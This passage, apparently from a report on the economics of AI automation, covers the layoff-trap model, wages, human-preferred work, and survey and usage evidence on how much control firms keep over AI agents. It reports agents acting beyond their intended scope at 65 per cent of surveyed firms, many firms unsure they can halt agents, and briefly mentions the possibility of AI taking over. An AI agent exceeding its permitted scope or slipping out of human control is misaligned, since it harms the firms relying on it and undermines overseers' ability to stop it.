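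Critics have replied that AI research is unusually easy to automate. It happens mostly on computers, and few rules require a human to do it. AI companies know the work well and own detailed records of it. The researchers earn very high salaries, so even an expensive machine could be worth buying. Mistakes matter less than in many jobs, because one excellent idea can make up for a hundred bad ones, whereas a surgeon's later successes can't make up for a patient's death. Medical scientists spend much of their time handling samples, so they are not a good guide to AI research.

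Events in 2026 have mostly supported the critics' view of what comes first. AI has advanced much faster in programming and mathematics, which AI researchers use every day, than in the mix of work that the Remote Labor Index tests. The issue of Import AI that reported the 16.1 per cent success rate also covered Anthropic's Fable models writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Engineers who can write good kernels are rare and expensive to hire.

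AI companies want machines that do research. Anthropic, for example, plans to have AI improve AI. The companies are also spending heavily to make models better at work of all kinds. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that the labs are "laser focused" on increasing the computing they use for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. For this training, the labs buy products such as Mechanize's simulated workplaces.

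How much other customers will pay for research is harder to tell, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports those sales separately. So far, the clearest demand for automated AI researchers comes from the companies that build AI. This is derived demand, since these companies want better research so they can sell better models, and most of their revenue comes from businesses with ordinary work to do. So even if Erdil and Barnett are wrong about which jobs AI will automate first, they may still be right about who ultimately pays for AI.

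## Would demand last if workers lost their wages?

Businesses can pay for AI only while they have customers, and most customers live on wages. If machines take over the work and wages disappear, sales could fall, and demand for the machines would fall with them. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, former US labour secretary Robert Reich (2026) writes that he often asks people in the AI industry who will buy its products after it has destroyed millions of jobs, and that they have no answer.

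In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas illustrates the problem with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, the workers pick coconuts instead and benefit from cheaper fish. When machines take over the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts, so the island sells 200 and nobody has a reason to order another machine.

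### Why would firms destroy their own sales?

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that firms would go on replacing workers even if they could foresee the fall in demand, because each firm keeps everything it saves by replacing a worker but shares the resulting loss of sales with its competitors.

In their model, *N* identical firms share a market equally. A worker costs *w* a year and a machine costs *c*, so a firm saves *w* − *c* on each job it automates. The displaced worker spends less, which reduces the industry's sales by *l*, so each firm loses *l*/*N* in sales.

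Suppose the worker costs $60,000 and the machine $18,000, so the firm saves $42,000. Benefits or a worse job replace 30 per cent of the worker's wage, so the worker also loses $42,000. If the worker would have spent half of that on the industry's products, the industry loses *l* = $21,000 in sales. With ten firms, the one that automated the job loses $2,100 of this, and the other nine lose $18,900 between them.

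Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so the model adds a cost that rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to *k* for the hardest. Each firm automates until the next job would cost more than it saves:

share of jobs that each firm automates = (*w* − *c* − *l*/*N*) / *k*

If the firms wanted to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss of sales:

share that suits them jointly = (*w* − *c* − *l*) / *k*

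A tax of *l*(1 − 1/*N*) on each automated job would close the gap, because it would charge each firm for exactly the losses it causes other firms. The table uses the figures above, with *k* set at $60,000.

| Number of firms | Share of the loss that falls on other firms | Corrective tax per automated job | Jobs automated without the tax | Extra profit per job in the firm, compared with no automation |
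| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | $0 | 35% | $3,675 |
| 2 | 50% | $10,500 | 52.5% | $2,756 |
| 10 | 90% | $18,900 | 66.5% | $698 |
| 100 | 99% | $20,790 | 69.7% | $73 |

With the tax, firms would automate 35 per cent of jobs in every row. Without it, competition makes them automate up to twice as much, and they earn almost none of the profit they hoped for.

Firms can also end up worse off than if none had automated. Suppose the machine costs $45,000, so it saves only $15,000, and every job is equally easy to automate. If all ten firms replace everyone, each firm saves $15,000 but loses $21,000 in sales for each job. A firm that kept its workers while the other nine automated would lose $18,900 in sales per job and save nothing. So each firm automates, and would break any voluntary agreement not to.

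More productive AI widens the gap between the actual and the jointly best level of automation. If a machine produces twice as much as the worker did, a firm that automates more than its rivals has more to sell and can take some of their customers. All the firms try this, but their customers have no more money than before, so each firm still gets a tenth of the total. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that customers benefit from the lower prices, which their measure of welfare leaves out. AI that is merely cheaper usually raises both levels of automation by the same amount.

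In this model, losing customers doesn't end firms' demand for robots, even when the robots leave both workers and owners poorer. A universal basic income wouldn't reduce that demand either. People would have more to spend, but a firm would still save the same amount by replacing a worker. Of the policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider, only the tax fully corrects the problem.

The model is more useful for explaining why firms don't hold back from automating than for predicting how many machines they would buy in a slump. Each firm in the model always produces the same amount and cuts its price until everything sells, whereas a real firm with few customers would close a factory and cancel its orders for machines. In the basic version, owners also spend none of their profits on the industry's products.

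### Who else would buy?

When a firm replaces a $60,000 worker with an $18,000 machine, the other $42,000 goes to the firm's owners or, if competition lowers prices, to its customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that the problem disappears if owners spend at least *l*/(*w* − *c*) of their income on the industry's products. That share is half with the $18,000 machine, but 140 per cent with the $45,000 machine, which is impossible. Machines that barely save money are therefore the most dangerous, because they remove a whole wage and create little income to replace it.

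In *Life after work*, Mechanize founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much richer. They think the income people already receive from investments, rent and government payments will grow enormously. They compare humanity's future with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They also note that social spending in developed countries has risen over a century from less than 10 per cent of output to between 15 and 35 per cent.

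This answers the claim that nobody would be left to buy anything, since pensioners' spending creates demand just as workers' spending does. It is less convincing about who would have the money. Qatar's citizens live off natural gas as well as migrants' work, and a country that rents its AI from foreign companies would have fewer profits to tax. Governments also fund much of their social spending by taxing wages, so they would need other revenue just as more people needed support. Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider the risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies.

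Imas worked out what it would take for lost wages to shrink the economy. In a simple version, output is:

output = baseline spending / (1 − average share of extra income that people spend)

Suppose workers spend 90 per cent of any extra income and owners spend 20 per cent. If workers receive 60 per cent of all income, the average share spent is 62 per cent, and baseline spending of 38, which does not depend on income, gives an output of 100. If AI cuts the workers' share of income to 5 per cent, the average share spent falls to 23.5 per cent. Lower prices raise baseline spending to 40, but output still falls to about 52.

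That calculation assumes that whatever the owners save disappears from the economy. If they invest it, output need not fall, but in Imas's example investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than 50 per cent. Imas, who teaches at the University of Chicago and works for Google DeepMind, thinks a contraction is unlikely because people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably act before one happened. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Imas in June 2026, found it hard to believe that owners would stop building data centres just as AI became able to do everything.

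If Patel is right, the owners' investment is itself demand for robots. A mine can sell metal to a factory that makes robots for mines, and an owner who cares more about growing richer than about buying things may keep paying for both. Robot makers can therefore depend much less on consumers than the island story suggests. But investment can rise without making anyone richer. In a simulation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), consumption fell by 26 per cent as automation increased, while spending on replacing worn-out capital rose by 82 per cent because capital was assumed to wear out faster in a more automated economy.

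Central banks can also affect whether demand lasts. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which the share of tasks done by machines rises from 40 to 43 per cent. The economy could then produce 10 per cent more. But if the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, output falls by about seven per cent, because income moves from workers, who spend it, to owners, who mostly save it. Firms want to automate more but expect to sell less, and these two effects cancel exactly, so investment does not change. If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, investment rises quickly and output eventually grows by the full 10 per cent.

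Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, and a real central bank would probably try to counter one. But it might have to accept higher inflation at first, and might later be unable to cut interest rates far enough below zero. Their model suggests that a slump would stop the market for machines from growing but wouldn't make it collapse.

Workers also fund some of the investment in machines by saving part of their wages. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation first raises national income by 7.8 per cent. Wages then fall, young workers save less, and the capital stock shrinks by 65 per cent. National income ends up 4.2 per cent below where it began. If people save a larger share of their wages, the same technology leaves them permanently better off.

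Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, use "breakaway" to mean the point at which automation no longer needs workers' savings. It comes when the owners of machines save enough from their own income to pay for the next round of automation. This can happen even if further automation reduces total output, provided it moves enough income to owners, who save a larger share of it than workers do. Edhan and Hellman don't estimate when a real economy would reach breakaway. A collapse in wages could slow automation by cutting off some of its funding, but only before that point.

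### What if workers accept lower pay?

Job losses could also weaken the case for further automation by making labour cheap again, as San suggested. If the $60,000 wage falls to $40,000, replacing a worker with an $18,000 machine saves $22,000 instead of $42,000. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas include falling wages in one version of their model and find that they slow automation. But as long as workers cost more than machines and there are enough competing firms, firms still automate more than is in their joint interest. If wages fell to $18,000, the cost of the machine, firms would stop replacing workers.

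The outcome depends on whether machine costs fall faster than wages. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year and a machine $50,000, and each year wages fall by 20 per cent and machine costs by half. After one year, the worker costs $48,000 and the machine $25,000, so the saving from using the machine grows from $10,000 to $23,000.

| Year | Worker | Machine | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
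| 1 | $48,000 | $25,000 | $23,000 |
| 2 | $38,400 | $12,500 | $25,900 |
| 3 | $30,720 | $6,250 | $24,470 |
| 4 | $24,576 | $3,125 | $21,451 |

The saving from replacing a worker grows only while the machine's cost falls by more dollars a year than the wage does, as it does for the first two years. After that, each replacement saves the buyer less, although the machine remains far cheaper than the worker. If machine costs fell by only 10 per cent a year, the worker would be cheaper again by the second year.

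Falling wages also lower the risk that a firm can tolerate from a machine. A three per cent yearly risk of a $1 million failure costs an average of $30,000 a year, so if the firm can hire somebody for less than that, the machine isn't worth using even if it's free.

How far wages would fall depends on what else grows along with AI. An essay from Epoch AI uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

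*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

The letters stand for output, technology, labour and physical capital, as in Sytsma's formulas. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

wage = *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a*−1) × *K*^*b*

If AI can do everything a worker does, each AI system adds to the labour supply, *L*. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, and AI makes the labour supply ten times as large. If nothing else changes, output roughly quadruples and wages fall by 60 per cent, because ten times as many workers are sharing the same factories. If capital also grows tenfold, wages don't fall. Better technology can also prevent the fall, and AI might develop that technology by doing research.

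The essay's author thinks technology could keep wages up for many years but not forever, since some things, such as land, can't be multiplied. In the past, wages couldn't stay below what people needed to survive, because workers would have died and labour would have become scarce. AI removes that floor because it needs only energy and hardware. The author puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are guesses and don't cover any other income people might have.

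Falling wages would also hurt sellers of AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that if a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, the rent it earns falls with the wage. But the seller can make up for lower prices by supplying far more labour. In the tenfold example, machines do 90 per cent of the work at 40 per cent of the old wage, and earn about 3.6 times what all workers earned before. The world's present wage bill is therefore not a permanent limit on the market for robot labour. For the market to exceed it, though, there must be buyers for four times as much output, which the formula assumes.

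### Is AI a worker or a product?

Two well-supported economic principles give opposite predictions for the price of AI labour (Steven Byrnes, *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, 2025).

When a population grows, people find new things to do, so in the long run extra workers don't make labour worthless. If AI behaves like labour, its price should stay high however much of it there is, and people should still be able to earn a good living alongside it. If it behaves like a manufactured product instead, its price should keep falling, because companies respond to growing demand by building more factories and learning to make the product more cheaply. Byrnes guesses that an AI that outperforms any human would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run at today's prices, and nobody could live on a wage that low.

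Both principles can hold for a while if the economy grows fast enough. High prices for chips and robots give manufacturers a reason to make more, and low prices give entrepreneurs (who may themselves be AI systems) a reason to find new uses for them. Byrnes thinks supply and demand would keep increasing each other until the world economy was growing by much more than 100 per cent a year. That contradicts a third principle, that economies don't grow that fast, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

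In Byrnes's account, somebody can profit by making more AI when it is expensive, or by using more of it when it is cheap. Demand would fail only if people ran out of uses for AI faster than it became cheaper. A reader objected that a chip could become cheap compared with the whole economy and still be expensive compared with rice, so calling its price "high" need not conflict with calling it "low". That is a fair point about prices, but it doesn't undermine the account of demand.

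There is evidence from computing for both sides. In the interview with Patel, the economist Phil Trammell said the long fall in the price of computing was a sign that its value halves every 18 months, as people run out of good uses for it. Patel cited research by Chad Jones showing that computing has taken a shrinking share of the economy. But Patel also said that an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, although the world had far more computing power and better chips. Smarter models had made the old chip more useful. Three years is a short time, though, and a shortage of new chips could also have raised the price.

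Byrnes's argument assumes that AI remains under human law and doesn't take over, which Byrnes personally doubts.

### Work that people want a person to do

Some workers might keep their wages because customers want a human to do the job. Imas calls these jobs the relational sector, which includes more than singers and dancers. For example, patients might be happy for software to handle a doctor's paperwork and even make the diagnosis, but pay extra for a person to explain it.

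Some evidence suggests that people value human work for its own sake. According to a summary of Imas's *What Will Be Scarce?*, an experiment found that making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44 per cent if a human had made it and by 21 per cent if AI had. Starbucks also concluded, after years of automation, that cutting baristas had been a mistake, according to the same summary. Both cases come from a world where most people still have wages and human work is common. Imas says economists lack the data to tell how many jobs involve work that people value in this way.

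Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows how even a mild taste for human work could keep labour's share of income high. Suppose a person's satisfaction is:

10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

*K* is the amount of machine-made goods the person has, and *L* is the amount of human work. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much total satisfaction as human work, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. If prices reflect the value of one more unit and *L* stays at 1, human work receives 9 per cent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 per cent when *K* is 5 and 99 per cent when *K* is 10.

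Forethought doubts that this would happen, mainly because machines would keep producing new kinds of goods. People went on to invent cars and smartphones, but an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that they would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything else on songs. An evening at a human concert also takes time that people could spend on what machines offer, which may become very good. Some rich people would rather accumulate more capital than buy anyone's services, and in the long run they would own most of the wealth. Forethought concludes that a taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share of income but not prevent it. Wages could still rise if the economy grew enough to offset the smaller share.

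This kind of work leaves fewer jobs for robots, but it also helps people keep buying what robots make in other industries. It can't sustain that demand indefinitely by itself. If a barista's only customers are others who do this kind of work, and they all buy machine-made food and clothes, some of their money goes to the machines' owners with each purchase. Byrnes points out that human wealth would then dwindle to nothing unless people also had another source of income, such as shares or government payments. Without that income, the money returns to workers only if the owners also pay for human service.

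## Do firms hold back machines they cannot control?

A firm with plenty of customers may still turn down a cheap machine, because one bad failure can cost more than the machine saves. The tolerable risk, *p*\*, is the level of risk at which a careful employer would refuse the machine. In surveys, executives mostly describe themselves as careful employers, but what they and their staff let AI agents do differs somewhat from that description.

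### A month of second thoughts

In July 2026, 75 per cent of companies with AI agents either let them change live software without human review or were working towards it. In August the figure was 56 per cent (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). VentureBeat, a technology news site, got both figures by surveying its readers and panel members.

The question combined current practice with plans. In August only 32 per cent of these companies already allowed such changes, and only for particular low-risk agents or changes. The other 24 per cent hoped to do so within a year. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

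VentureBeat's August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with agents. Even with a random sample of 118, the 56 per cent could be wrong by nine points either way, and these respondents were volunteers. More of them had the final say on buying AI than in July, but that can't explain the fall. Such buyers were more permissive than average in July, at 88 per cent, so having more of them should have raised the total, but their own figure fell to 61 per cent.

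The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent in the same month, which is a better reason for doubt. Few companies change their testing software that quickly, so the August group probably differed from the July group in other ways too. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* gives the June figure as 66 per cent, so the share rose before it fell. June's figure seems to include companies without agents, and on that basis August's was 47 per cent. Three readings that rise and fall like this are weak evidence of a retreat.

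The July survey also found that companies whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed in use were the most likely to remove people from the loop, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. The most likely explanation is that companies that give agents more freedom have more failures, but those failures had not yet made the companies take that freedom back.

### Look-up only, or free to sign contracts?

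Other surveys differ on how much freedom agents have. In May 2026 PYMNTS, a publisher that covers payments, surveyed 60 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Its report, *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), found that every wholesaler, 90 per cent of retailers and 85 per cent of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. Five per cent of retailers let agents act if a person approved, and no company let them act entirely on their own. If the 60 executives were split evenly among the three industries, that five per cent would be one retailer.

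These companies did use AI. The wholesalers used it for 35 of the 75 tasks PYMNTS asked about, including writing contracts and watching for security threats.

EY, which advises companies on AI, and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics got very different answers when they surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders. Forty-one per cent said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Agents could start financial transactions at 21 per cent of organisations and sign contracts at 19 per cent. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 people at companies with over $500 million in revenue and found that AI had still more freedom. More than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval, as Pogorelec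 (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. Vanson Bourne asked about five kinds of AI, including predictive analytics and older process automation, so a program that has flagged suspicious card payments for ten years would count. EY's figure includes an organisation with a single agent that approves refunds, if someone there considers refunds material. PYMNTS asked about agents in three industries that mostly move and build physical things. A wholesaler that only lets agents read data and a bank that lets one sign contracts could therefore both be answering truthfully, but these surveys don't show what a typical agent may do at a typical company.

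Delays seem to be more common than refusals. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI between April and June 2026. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), 75 per cent said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, and 48 per cent said their agents could start and complete tasks across several workflows. The 75 per cent figure is hard to interpret because compliance delays all sorts of projects, including ones where nobody doubts that the owner can control the system. For example, a lawyer might take three weeks to check where a system stores customers' addresses.

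Some firms do stop AI agent projects, partly because of security concerns. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that agents had gone beyond their intended scope at 65 per cent of the companies, with a measurable effect at 29 per cent. Companies had paused indefinitely or ended about 30 per cent of their agent pilots, and security was a major factor in nearly half of those cases, or roughly one pilot in seven overall. However, 46 per cent of the leaders said they were already extending agents across several departments.

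### Who gains from the answers?

Cequence sells security for software and AI agents, IBM sells software for governing AI, and EY sells advice on governing it. All three benefit if executives believe that agents are becoming hard to control and that good controls pay for themselves. EY, for example, found that 99 per cent of organisations had an agent problem or near miss in the past year, but it did not ask how serious the problems were, so the figure could include minor errors.

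The claims that firms benefit from control have a different weakness, which is that cause and effect may be reversed. *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap* (Athens CEO, 2026) reports IBM's finding that organisations which build control into their AI systems use 16 times as many agents as those that govern by hand. Better control may have given these companies the confidence to use more agents. But a company with thousands of agents can't govern them by hand, so these companies may well have had many agents before they built in control.

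EY reports a similar pattern. Among the 6 per cent of organisations that it considers to have full controls, 54 per cent were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33 per cent of the rest. This is consistent with control making buyers bolder, but the finding rests on about 105 organisations, and companies keen on agents may simply be more likely both to adopt controls and to give agents more freedom.

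Survey sponsors' interests don't explain all of the reported distrust. In July 2025, only 6 per cent of 603 business and technology leaders said their companies fully trusted AI agents to run core processes on their own, according to Lichtenberg's *HBR* (2025). Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation, sponsored that survey. Both have agents to sell, so they would presumably have preferred a higher number.

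The bigger problem is that executives may not know what their own companies do. In EMA's survey, 94 per cent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only about a third of the same group said their companies gave agents the minimum access required for the job. This suggests that executives' statements about caution should be read as descriptions of company policy, which may differ from practice.

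### What users do with the approval button

Judging by their spending, companies do not appear to be holding back. Businesses already pay OpenAI and Anthropic about $85 billion a year. IBM (2026) surveyed another 2,000 technology executives between January and April, and two-thirds said they had to answer for AI systems they couldn't realistically supervise. They nevertheless expected to have 38 per cent more agents by 2027, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. People Matters' *67% CIOs and CTOs held accountable for AI systems* reports that they also expected AI's share of technology budgets to rise from just under 15 per cent in 2025 to nearly 25 per cent in 2027.

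Spending on agents doesn't measure how much freedom they get. The best evidence of that is a record of what people did when software needed their permission to act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40 per cent.

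Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They had stopped approving each step and intervened when something looked wrong. This trend may partly reflect which users stay, since a programmer who distrusts the agent is unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

By summer 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97 per cent of the permission requests they did see, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Programmers therefore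 seem to care a lot about what the agent sets out to do and much less about each step it takes.

Anthropic benefits from showing that customers trust its agents, but these figures at least record what customers did. They mostly cover programming, where a user can usually undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file. An accountant would find it harder to reverse a mistaken payment. In August, Anthropic began replacing manual approval with an automated check. It made the check the default for individuals and teams, but at first left it optional for large companies so that their administrators could review it.

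Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models outside Claude Code. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take about eight that nobody could undo. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, and some of the riskiest were probably tests.

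Data from Ramp, which provides company payment cards and can see when businesses use AI, support the same conclusion. If agents worked around the clock, about 14 per cent of the week's use would fall on a Sunday. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

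One reader objected that customers send most of their requests on weekdays, so an agent that answered them alone would also have little to do on Sundays. This objection is fair for customer service but weaker for programming, where a backlog of jobs could keep an unsupervised agent busy all weekend.

Another reader described a rule at the phone company AT&T, which reportedly uses nearly 500 agent workflows. Each starts under human oversight and is given more freedom only when its accuracy reaches the mid-to-high 90s. An agent that is right 97 per cent of the time still gets three jobs in a hundred wrong, so if the account is correct, AT&T must be giving this freedom to agents whose mistakes do little harm.

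### Two points of control

Psychologists have studied a similar reluctance to use much simpler machines. "Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to avoid a forecasting program after seeing it make mistakes, even when it makes fewer than people do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect program more readily if they could change its answers.

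In the first experiment, 288 people predicted American school students' percentile scores on a standardised maths test. They had some facts about each student and could earn more money by being accurate. Before starting, each person chose whether to use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied what people who chose the model could do with its forecasts.

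| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 32% |
| Change 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

In a second experiment, about 70 per cent of people chose the model whether they could move its forecasts by ten, five or only two percentiles, compared with 47 per cent of those who couldn't change them. The model was typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles, so a change of two could correct very little of its error. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result but cared little how much they had. People who could adjust the model also made better forecasts, mainly because more of them used it.

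A buyer who won't accept a machine that runs entirely alone may accept nearly the same machine with a pause button and a weekly report, which is encouraging for sellers of AI agents. But the experiment also weakens the hope that buyers' caution will make agents safe, since participants were satisfied by control that changed almost nothing.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, because Logg and colleagues studied advice, and a person who receives advice still makes the decision. PYMNTS found a similar division among large companies, which used AI for research and drafting but didn't let it act.

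*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the test with a different forecasting task and again found that people were significantly more willing to use a model they could adjust. That model made predictions, whereas an agent acts, and its owner may have only seconds to correct it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) studied a decision somewhat closer to an employer's. Participants could delegate tasks such as correcting grammar and planning travel to an AI, and they delegated more when they believed it was accurate.

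After seeing how the AI performed, however, they moved their beliefs only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, prescribes. Someone whose confidence should have risen by 20 points raised it by about ten. If managers are similar, they will be too slow to give good agents more freedom and to restrict bad ones.

### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxis have gone further than most software in replacing a worker completely, and their failures happen in public. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

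Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the accident. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors (GM) stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the accident wasn't the only cause.

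Much of that competition came from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, 100,000 in August 2024 and 400,000 in February 2026, when it raised $16 billion from investors. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses, but it fixed the software and kept expanding.

A failure of control ruined one seller of driverless taxis but did not end demand for them. Passengers in San Francisco could see that a driverless taxi had dragged somebody along the street, yet within a year or so they were taking far more driverless rides than before.

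But development was slow. Google began the project in 2009 and first offered the general public rides with nobody at the wheel in 2020. If a human driver completes 80 rides a week, 400,000 weekly rides are the work of 5,000 drivers, which isn't many for 17 years of development. Waymo expands city by city, keeps its cars within areas it has prepared for, and has staff who can give a car remote guidance when its software can't determine how to proceed.

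The case is also less useful as evidence about markets than it looks, because California stopped Cruise before Cruise's customers had much chance to. Companies don't need a permit for an agent that pays invoices, and they can keep quiet if the agent pays the wrong people. Waymo also owns and operates its taxis. Because it bears most of the loss if its estimate of the risk is wrong, it doesn't have to convince a taxi firm that the estimate is right.

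### How does doubt become a price?

When an agent does damage, the law determines who pays. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had given him wrong information about fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that replaces a clerk with a chatbot should therefore expect to pay for the chatbot's mistakes much as it paid for the clerk's.

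The company may recover little of the money from whoever sold it the machine, because software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability to roughly what the customer paid in the past year. Under such a contract, a buyer who pays $10,000 a year for an agent and loses $1 million because of it can recover only about one per cent of the loss.

Lawmakers can move some of the cost to the seller. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective system can claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence. The maker will presumably charge more to cover such claims, so the machine's price will include part of the expected loss. But the rules protect only individuals, so a firm cannot use them to recover money it loses when its own AI agent pays the wrong supplier.

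With insurance, an owner can pay a yearly premium instead of bearing the remaining uncertainty. The machine described earlier saves its owner $35,000 a year before losses from failures. An insurer might charge the expected loss plus 25% for its own costs and profit.

| Insurer's estimate of the yearly risk | Largest possible loss | Premium | Owner's saving after the premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
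| 1% | $1 million | $12,500 | $22,500 |
| 2% | $1 million | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| 3% | $1 million | $37,500 | −$2,500 |
| 3% | $100,000 | $3,750 | $31,250 |

The premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. If the true risk is 1 per cent but the seller has no records to prove it, the insurer may charge as if it were 3 per cent, and the firm will turn down a machine worth buying. As the last row shows, limiting how much money the agent can move without approval is a cheaper solution than years of record-keeping.

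The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. The cars led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have caused about 78 and 26. Waymo had an interest in the result, but insurance claims are harder to manipulate than survey answers. With a safety record this good, an insurer could charge less to cover driverless cars than human drivers.

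Software agents rarely come with such a history, and some insurers would rather not set a price. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Companies can still use agents without this cover. A large company can pay for an occasional $1 million mistake out of its profits, but the same mistake might bankrupt a small one, so exclusions discourage small firms most.

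### Stopped, slowed or confined?

When firms cannot control agents, they mostly limit them to work where a person can check the result or where a mistake does little harm. Programming fits both, which helps to explain why programmers click "approve" 97 per cent of the time while wholesalers won't let an agent place an order. It also explains how the same executives can distrust agents and still buy more of them.

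The limits can loosen over time. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) found that 61 per cent of leaders expect most of the agents in use to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. This is only a forecast, and Deloitte sells advice on AI, but Claude Code's users and Waymo's passengers have already accepted more autonomy as they gained experience. In these cases, doubts about control slowed adoption at first and then faded.

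The doubts may not have worn off for good reasons. In EY's survey, 83 per cent of organisations used agents for lower-risk internal work, but only 65 per cent said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. At least 18 per cent were therefore using agents without being sure they could stop them at once. These firms went ahead without being sure of even the simplest part of an owner's control, perhaps because they hadn't yet had a very expensive failure.

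Sellers of robot labour can tolerate confinement. In the hotel example, a robot that needed a person to check its work still saved $28.50 of a $30 wage. Sellers mainly lose tasks that take nearly as long to check as to do, and tasks in which a single mistake could ruin the buyer.

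## Who has to be in control?

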